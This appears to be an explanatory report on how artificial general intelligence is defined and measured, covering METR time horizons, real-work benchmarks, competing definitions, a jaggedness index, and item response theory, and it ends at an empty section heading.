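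The scale does not count the time an expert spent learning beforehand, so a chess grandmaster's one-second glance at a board counts as one second, even though it draws on years of practice. Measuring the months of training a bright graduate would need before attempting a task would account for this learning, but it would miss a difficulty that task length captures. For example, a graduate needs no special training to spend a month planning an event, but the AI systems of 2023 could not do it.

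Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but a machine can divide it into sections and summarise them separately. Designing a new kind of laser sensor might also take a month, but the work is harder to divide because the designer has to form new concepts and build later ideas on earlier ones.

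### How METR calculates a time horizon

Nobody has tested a system on "most cognitive tasks" at every length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on a narrower set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the system is expected to complete at a stated success rate.

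For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR uses logistic regression to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve has this form:

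odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so success and failure are equally likely.

Suppose a system completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to ¼, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times as long, so b is 1 and the odds halve each time the length doubles.

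| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The system's 50% time horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results do not fall exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the h and b that fit them best. b matters to anyone who needs reliability. If b were 0.5 instead of 1, a system with the same two-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of only seven and a half minutes.

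The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The system's success rate averages about 50% across tasks of that length, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

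### Long tasks and the limits of the scale

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives 50% time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task suite was nearly saturated and had far fewer very long tasks than short ones.

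METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

Even the shorter horizons are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler recalculated them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the comparison between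 older and newer models is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so milestones at these three points should not be treated as equal steps, even though each is ten times the last.

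METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any eight-hour day of work. Its human testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so an employee who already knew the project would often be faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer cannot score. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

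In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgment.

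One open-ended task was to design a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". These two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but the second at least shows a year of improvement that a count of useful tests would not show.

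### Tests on real work

Other researchers take their tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

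The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

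Newer models have passed both figures, but the gap between the figures is still informative because the systems tested were from about the same time. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer, and many called for video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files. Someone who read only one result would have concluded that AI was either close to doing professional work or nowhere near it, depending on which result they read.

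In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Hong tested six models on work from Epoch AI, the research group that employs her. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff, and no model met it on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

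The models' average marks were much better than their pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. That result fits METR's warning about background knowledge, because a contractor also has less of it than an employee. All the tasks came from one organisation, so the study doesn't show how the models would do in a law firm or a hospital. It does show that a system can earn most of the marks for a piece of work and still fall short of what an employer wants.

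### What the choice of tasks decides

These definitions have practical advantages. An employer can do more with "completes half of two-hour software tasks" than with a score for working memory. The fraction of jobs, the percentile and the time horizon all measure degrees of ability. People can also use these definitions without first agreeing on what intelligence is or whether human faculties apply to machines.

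The disadvantage is that the choice of tasks largely determines the result. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of these areas are less reliable. An average horizon would depend heavily on how many tasks came from each area.

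Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to under an agreed procedure. This would make it harder for developers to prepare for a fixed list, but scores from different years would not be fully comparable. The human baseline can also change. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an AI accountant should be compared with an accountant who uses AI, and the standard would rise as AI improved.

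Definitions based on economic value also have trouble excluding narrow tools. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn it into $1 million within several months. A program that was good at trading and nothing else might pass. Such a program would find it harder to meet the employment test or the definition in OpenAI's charter, because both cover many kinds of work. However, Nilsson refers to "AI programs" and the charter to "systems", both in the plural, so a large collection of specialised programs could arguably meet either definition. Chollet would add that developers can make a system skilled at a known job by using enough training data. Levels of AGI partly avoids both problems by assessing individual systems and requiring them to learn new skills.

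A more basic disagreement is whether to count physical work. Nilsson's test includes cooks and plumbers, since people do those jobs. Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities make a system more general but should not be required, partly because robotics lags behind other areas of AI. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears to include physical work, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that it meant something narrower. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index concentrate on work people can do at a computer.

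Whether physical work counts can by itself decide whether a system meets the charter's definition. Suppose that a third of all economically valuable work is physical, and that an AI outperforms people at 70% of non-physical work but cannot do any physical work. It then outperforms people at about 47% of all economically valuable work, which is less than half, so it is AGI only if physical work is excluded.

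## Comparing the definitions and choosing one

Anyone who wants to know whether a system is AGI, or how close it is, first has to choose one of these definitions. Shane Legg helped write two lists of criteria for judging definitions, one with Marcus Hutter in 2007 and one with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024. The lists conflict and favour different definitions.

### Two lists of criteria

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter compared eleven tests by twelve properties. They wanted a test to be:

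- *valid*, so that it captures intelligence and not something related to it
- *informative*, giving a number or a set of numbers instead of a pass or fail
- *dynamic*, so that it measures learning over time
- *wide in range*, from very low intelligence to superintelligence, and *general* enough for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm
- *unbiased* towards any culture or species, and *universal*, meaning not centred on human beings
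- *fundamental*, so that new technology does not force anyone to revise it
- *formal*, *objective* and *fully defined*, with no human judges and no parts left open
- *practical*, meaning quick and automatic

The Turing test lacks several of these properties. It gives only a pass or a fail, so it offered researchers little guidance while every machine was far from passing. The result also depends on the judges. One judge took a human participant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

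A test of text compression avoids both problems. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1, since they can also use the meaning to guess what comes next. Legg and Hutter doubted that a good compressor would easily become a general AI. The success of language models has weakened that doubt, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent.

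The second list comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, who reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. This rules out requiring consciousness or a resemblance to the brain.
2. Require both generality and good performance.
3. Include cognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
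4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not just the end.

The criteria in both lists are based on systems' behaviour and allow for degrees. The lists differ most on whether humans should be the standard. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species, and objected that even modern IQ tests cover only abilities that matter to people. Morris and colleagues compare machines with skilled adults on tasks that people value.

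The lists also differ on whether a test should change and how it should be scored. Legg and Hutter wanted a "fundamental" test that never needs revision, but Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that testers keep extending, because the tasks people value change. Legg and Hutter also wanted automatic scoring, whereas Morris and colleagues expect the most realistic tasks to be open-ended tasks that may need human judgement.

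The 2007 list suits a scientific measure meant to apply to any possible machine, while the 2024 list suits people who must make decisions about machines that will work alongside them. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that a neutral measure is possible, because any definition of intelligence implies a view about which abilities are desirable. One of their examples is universal intelligence, and its history supports them. Legg and Hutter rated it free of subjective criteria, but Hutter later helped show how much it depends on the choice of reference machine.

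### The four families side by side

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's definition both belong to the family based on reasoning and learning, but they have separate rows in the table because they differ on almost every point.

| Definition | What it measures | Whose performance is the standard | What it leaves out | Where the grades come from | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
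| Reasoning and learning (Legg and Hutter) | Reward across all computable environments | Nobody's | How the system got its ability; what people value | The definition, once someone picks a reference machine | Nobody exactly; any researcher can approximate it |
| Reasoning and learning (Chollet) | Skill gained for a given amount of knowledge and experience | People, through the choice of tasks and assumed knowledge | Skill that developers built in or bought with practice | The definition, but only through proxies | Anyone who can invent new tasks and keep them secret |
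| Faculties | Separate mental abilities | A well-educated adult, or a sample of adults | Physical skill; abilities that people lack | Test scores, with weights and pass marks added by hand | Anyone, where good tests exist |
| Cultural transmission | Learning from others, improving on it and passing it on | A demonstrator, or a lone agent with equal experience | Discovery without a teacher | Steps partly from the definition; cut-offs added by hand | Researchers with a simulated world |
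| Human tasks | Share, quality or length of the tasks completed | Skilled workers | How the system got its skill; usually physical work | Percentiles and working times, after someone picks the tasks | Organisations that can pay professionals |

The grades that follow most directly from a definition, those of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, are also the hardest to calculate. Working times and percentiles are easy to understand and can be measured, but they depend on a list of tasks that is not part of the definition.

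### Five verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Legg and Hutter's definition can't currently be used to decide whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent. Nobody has estimated the model's universal intelligence, and the scale has no threshold above which a system counts as generally intelligent.

Chollet's definition, as ARC Prize applies it, gives one of the more favourable results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, the AGI Society lists scores of 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Even the higher score is for only one kind of task, while ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can acquire.

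Astra probably does not meet the definition based on faculties. It has no published score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. But matching a well-educated adult requires strength in every domain, and Astra guessed on about half of the factual questions it did not know the answer to.

Astra met part of the cultural definition in Liu's experiment. It could learn from a predecessor's note and teach a successor, but it did not meet the standard for accumulation.

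The answer appears to be no under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since even the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on every task to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" is therefore true if generality alone is enough for general intelligence, as Agüera y Arcas believes, but on present evidence it is false under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

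### Why jagged ability makes the choice matter more

The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that these differences once seemed unimportant. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, or from a preschooler to a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet the first definition years before the last.

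Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which expresses how much people differ. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The list of z-scores is the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of those z-scores:

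J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² ÷ N)

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, has a J of 0. The worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model and task | Model's score | Human average | σ | z |
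|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual puzzles | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual puzzles | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8 | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. J fell from 1.50 to 0.91, mostly because the newer model was much better at the puzzles.

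These figures illustrate the method and are not a finding about the models. They also show that the method is weakened by ceilings in the tests. No model can score above 2.50 in the mathematics column or 1.57 in the puzzle column, so a model that answered everything correctly would still have a J of about 0.47. A model can also look smoother only because the test of its best skill has no harder questions.

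The choice of human baseline also affects J. The human mathematics scores come from an expert group. Ordinary adults would do so much worse on AIME that Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score against them would presumably reach the cap of 3, which would raise its J to 2.01.

Choosing the tasks means choosing a definition again. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: ten to twenty cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the tasks people actually use AI for. Lists of practical skills range from 232 work activities in an American database to about 14,000 skills in a European one. A model could perform evenly across one list but unevenly across another.

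They also describe AGI as a *floor*, a general level of ability above which a system's best skills rise as spikes. Levels of AGI instead requires a given level of performance on *most* tasks. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 95% of tasks and is useless at the rest could count as Expert AGI under this older rule, but on a strict reading its floor would be close to zero.

A system's strongest abilities may matter more to society than its weakest ones. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who can do what the machine cannot. Smooth systems might have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. Jagged systems could also transform some industries before any system meets a definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues also mention that advanced systems might learn to remove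 their own weaknesses. All of these are hypotheses, but if the last one is right, the definitions might converge again.

### The case that AGI has arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading language models were general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they attempted, the kinds of input they accepted, the languages they used, and their ability to follow instructions for a new task. They emphasised the last because earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was far slower and less reliable than today's machines.

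Morris and colleagues replied that performance must be measured alongside generality, since a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is not general enough. Models have since improved enough to largely answer this objection for mathematics, but not for factual questions.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a more demanding case in *Nature* in 2026. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they looked for breadth across domains and depth within them, and sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 experiment mistook GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues concluded that models had reached the first two tiers, and that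 few humans reach the third.

Their best argument is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. We call people intelligent without requiring them to be perfect, master every subject or have a working body. They also argue that invented facts should not disqualify a machine, because people have false memories. But they excuse each weakness separately, by pointing to people who share it. A machine may have many of these weaknesses at once, in a combination that hardly any person has.

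### The case that it has not

Todd reviewed four prominent definitions in early 2026 and found that AI met none of them. Models already exceeded people at reading and recalling text and were expert at coding tasks that took several hours. They were worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with people who tried to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of this evidence is out of date. Todd also listed simple web navigation as a weakness, but Astra's later score on OSWorld 2.0 makes that doubtful.

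Some people reply that the models are intelligent enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that if nobody has built that software, nobody has AGI yet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both views. A better harness closed almost the whole gap, so the model had the ability, but it couldn't fully use it until someone built the harness.

Todd also has a practical reason for drawing the line at human level. AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while AI that can do almost everything could act as an additional workforce. If people call today's systems generally intelligent and life goes on as before, they may stop taking warnings about later systems seriously.

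Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to the evidence itself, arguing that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when there was little evidence, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, and the models did not.

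Both examples support using harder tests more than they support examining the machine's internals. A different task would reveal the pigeon's limits, and a test that asked for confidence ratings would reveal the model's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make the same point more generally, arguing that if a system passes a test without deserving to, the test should be amended. Eryk Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the argument in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that what a system does determines whether it has a mind. Someone who rejects functionalism will not accept any behavioural test as enough, but then needs another way to tell whether a system is intelligent.

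Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount AI's proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some problems had stayed open through obscurity. That reason doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is among the most famous in mathematics. Their economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do. Their claim that others have redefined AGI is right only if the term's history starts with Legg, Hutter and Goertzel, because Gubrud's earlier definition was about replacing people at work.

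Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states its definition. Models are general by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but they cannot yet replace skilled people at most work. The remaining disagreement is over how well success on tests carries over to unfamiliar situations, a factual question that better testing can answer.

### The case for dropping the term

Toner accepts that "AGI" was a useful term in the early 2000s, when every real system was narrow and the term gave a rough direction. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and short of others, so the term no longer gives a direction. Toner would instead name the event that matters, such as AI fully automating AI research, adapting as well as people do, or sustaining itself without human help. For AI far beyond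 today's, she suggests "superintelligence", which may also need replacing eventually because, she admits, it is another cloud, only more distant.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that treating AGI as a research goal also does harm. The shared word creates an impression of agreement, and its vagueness makes claims hard to refute. In their view, pursuing AGI also hides value judgements, lets commercial incentives determine the goal, postpones decisions about which kinds of generality are worth having, and excludes affected communities and other disciplines from those decisions. They recommend replacing it with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

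They concede that careful work such as Levels of AGI avoids some of these problems. They still reject better definitions as a solution, because people want AGI to be a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. This is a good argument against organising a field around AGI, but a weaker one against measuring progress towards it, since a researcher can report progress by several definitions without making any of them the goal.

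The term "AGI" will also be hard to avoid. Todd would prefer more precise language but notes that the alternatives have not caught on with the public. Some government policies already refer to AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang, quoted in Scientific American, calls a regulation that fits every definition "simply impossible". People who write or interpret such rules therefore have to specify a definition.

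### Which definition suits which question

| Question | Definition to use | What to report with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system learn something its developers did not prepare it for? | Chollet's | The harness, and what the system may already have known |
| Which human abilities does it still lack? | Faculties | Every score separately, and which tools the system could use |
| What work could it take over? | Human tasks | The task list, the success rate and the people in the comparison |
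| Could a population of such systems build up knowledge? | Cultural transmission | The result for a lone system with the same total experience |
| How do two learning algorithms compare in theory? | Legg and Hutter's | The reference machine |
| Has a legal or contractual threshold been reached? | A named event, not "AGI" | Who decides, and by what procedure |

The human-task definition is the best for ordering intermediate milestones, because tasks can be ranked by length. It is poor at explaining why a system has stopped improving, but the definition based on faculties can help with that. If a model's time horizon stalled at a few days, for example, researchers could use its scores for memory and planning to decide where to look for the cause. Chollet's definition adds a check on both, because it discounts skill that came from training for the test.

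## Turning a definition into graded tests and a score

A definition of general intelligence rarely specifies where one step towards it ends and the next begins. Whoever uses the definition has to choose the steps, build tasks for them, try the tasks on people and then combine the results. The same domain scores can put GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI or at zero, depending on how they are combined.

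### Choosing what makes the steps

Child development provides a ready-made series of milestones. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided it into four stages. Babies explore through their senses and movements, and discover that a hidden toy still exists. From about the age of two, children talk and pretend, but believe there is more juice when someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass. They stop making this mistake at about seven, when they can reason about things they can see and handle. From about eleven, they can also reason about abstractions. In 2009, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed a similar approach for AI, which they called an "AGI preschool". An AI with a robotic or simulated body would learn from a teacher through activities like those in a real preschool, and testers would follow its progress as they would a child's.

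A scale like this works only if machines acquire abilities in roughly the order children do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the separate marks behind GPT-5's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The model earned full marks for calculus but none for judging rhythms or for finding a card-sorting rule from feedback, both of which children can usually do before they learn calculus.

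*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) also draws on developmental psychology, but its milestones are seven scenarios, each a whole situation that a system must handle. In one, the system learns to play a range of unfamiliar video games. In others, it is placed in a preschool, learns school subjects, or has to understand a text or a story. The best known is the coffee test, which MIRI traces to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

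Machines have since made very uneven progress on these scenarios. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading. The closest test to the video-game scenario is ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on it with the right harness. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that systems can't memorise them. GPT-4 already had full marks for science and history in 2023, but it learned from a vast body of text rather than from lessons, so it could pass school exams without having shown that it could learn in a classroom. Most definitions have dropped physical tasks, so failing the coffee test no longer counts against a claim that a machine is AGI.

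Goertzel (2014), who had worked on the scenarios, later concluded that it may be fairly straightforward to tell when a machine reaches human level, but that metrics for partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic". The coffee test has this problem because a robot that finds the kitchen and then drops the mug fails, even though it has made some progress. Repeating the test in many unfamiliar kitchens gives a graded result, the share in which the robot makes coffee, which might rise from 3 of 50 one year to 20 of 50 the next.

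Levels of AGI uses human percentiles, which can grade performance on any task that people can attempt and don't assume that machines learn in any particular order. But how much a machine must improve to move up a percentile depends on how much people differ. Suppose the longest list of digits a person can repeat is between six and eight for almost everyone. A machine that improves from five digits to nine overtakes nearly the whole population, and further improvement hardly changes its percentile.

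### Building the tasks and the human baseline

Burnell and colleagues' percentile-based protocol has three stages: test the system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and place the system's scores within the range of human scores. Testers should keep the tasks secret and have a third party check them. They should also choose tasks that isolate one faculty, range from easy to very hard for people, and come in several formats. A second format could show, for example, whether a system did badly on a memory test only because it handles multiple-choice questions badly.

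For the human baseline, adults with at least an upper secondary education take the tests under the same conditions as the machine, including the same examples, answer format and tools. Tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues have no general rule for which tools to allow and would decide for each test.

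In the last stage, the testers score the system on each faculty by the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. If it outperforms 110 of 200 adults, it is at the 55th percentile. But the margin of error for a sample of this size runs from about the 48th to the 62nd percentile, so the testers could not be sure that the system had passed the median. Scores at the top of the scale are even less reliable, because the 99th percentile of such a sample depends on about two people.

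Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile: a system may score below the human median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on all ten. Scoring above the median on all ten is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would. A system that only just meets this standard therefore has fewer below-median faculties than most people in the sample.

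Errors also come from the tasks and the model. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar to each other, or may measure something other than the intended faculty. A model may also give very different answers to the same question. Burnell and colleagues want testers to estimate all this uncertainty before they treat a difference between two systems, or between a system and people, as real.

### What the 2026 hackathon produced

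DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, invited the public to build some of the missing tests between 17 March and 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced two prizes of $10,000 in each of five tracks and four grand prizes of $25,000.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two makers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the battle games, the player must learn by trial which creatures are effective against which. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Some models recognised the goal had changed but kept to their old plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model wrote that committing to the farm had been "a critical mistake", then added "I must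 finish what I started" and kept building.

Turn Bench is a prototype by the standards of DeepMind's own protocol. Its human baseline came from five testers, who found the games quite trivial. Its maker also concedes that the test doesn't resemble real use and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the prompt changes. A low score might mean that a model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out.

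The same post suggests measuring a model's confidence by having it bet instead of asking how sure it is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that maximises its expected score will answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). By varying the penalty, a tester can find the level of confidence at which the model starts to decline. The calculation assumes that the model is rational and neither seeks nor avoids risk.

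*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, in which models draw up shift schedules. Testers can compute the best possible schedule, so they can measure how close a model came to it without relying on human judgment.

The grand prizes are less reliably documented. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another went to an entry that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed as "blatant AI slop", meaning careless work by an AI. The article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence beyond those users' impressions. Even if an AI did write the entry, it could be a good test. But a prize doesn't establish that a test measures the ability it is named for, so the winning entries still need independent checks. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Burnell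 and colleagues were still working with academics on held-out tests.

In November 2026, DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, to address the randomness of models' answers. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This standard is much stricter, since a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in a three-week hackathon for tasks that the leading models still fail.

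### Allowing for the difficulty of the questions

The simplest score for a faculty is the percentage of correct answers, but this depends on how hard the questions were. Burnell and colleagues suggest *item response theory* as an alternative. This is a statistical method, long established in educational testing, that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has this form:

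odds of a correct answer = ability ÷ difficulty

Suppose system E gets 80% right on an easy test, where every question has a difficulty of 1. Its odds of answering correctly are 4 to 1, so its ability is 4. System F gets 50% right on a hard test, where every question has a difficulty of 8. Its odds are 1 to 1, so its ability is 8. F has the lower percentage but twice the ability. The model also predicts how each would do on the other's test.

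| | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 4 | 80% | 33% (predicted) |
| System F | 8 | 89% (predicted) | 50% |

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. This works only if the tests overlap. If E and F had answered no questions in common, and no other system had taken both tests, we could not tell from the results whether F's test was harder or F was weaker.

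A fuller version raises the ratio of ability to difficulty to a power, called the question's *discrimination*. For a system whose ability is twice the difficulty, a power of 2 gives odds of 4 and an 80% chance of success, while a power of 0.5 gives odds of about 1.4 and a 59% chance. Designers can drop questions with a power near zero, because strong and weak systems do equally well on them. If weak systems do better on a question than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the horizon as the ability and human working time as the difficulty. But METR fixes the difficulties beforehand from human times, whereas item response theory estimates them from the results.

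These models assume that all test-takers find the same questions hard, which isn't true of jagged systems. A spelling question might be easy for a person but hard for a model that does not receive text as single letters, while a calculus question might be the reverse. A designer should therefore fit a separate model for each faculty, and compare how the questions rank in difficulty for people and for machines before putting both on one scale.

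Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* tests how predictable individual answers are. From September to November 2026, entrants submitted programs that predicted whether an AI system had answered a given question correctly. The organisers judged the programs by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Accurate predictions could let testers estimate a system's ability from a small part of a long test.

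### Combining the faculties

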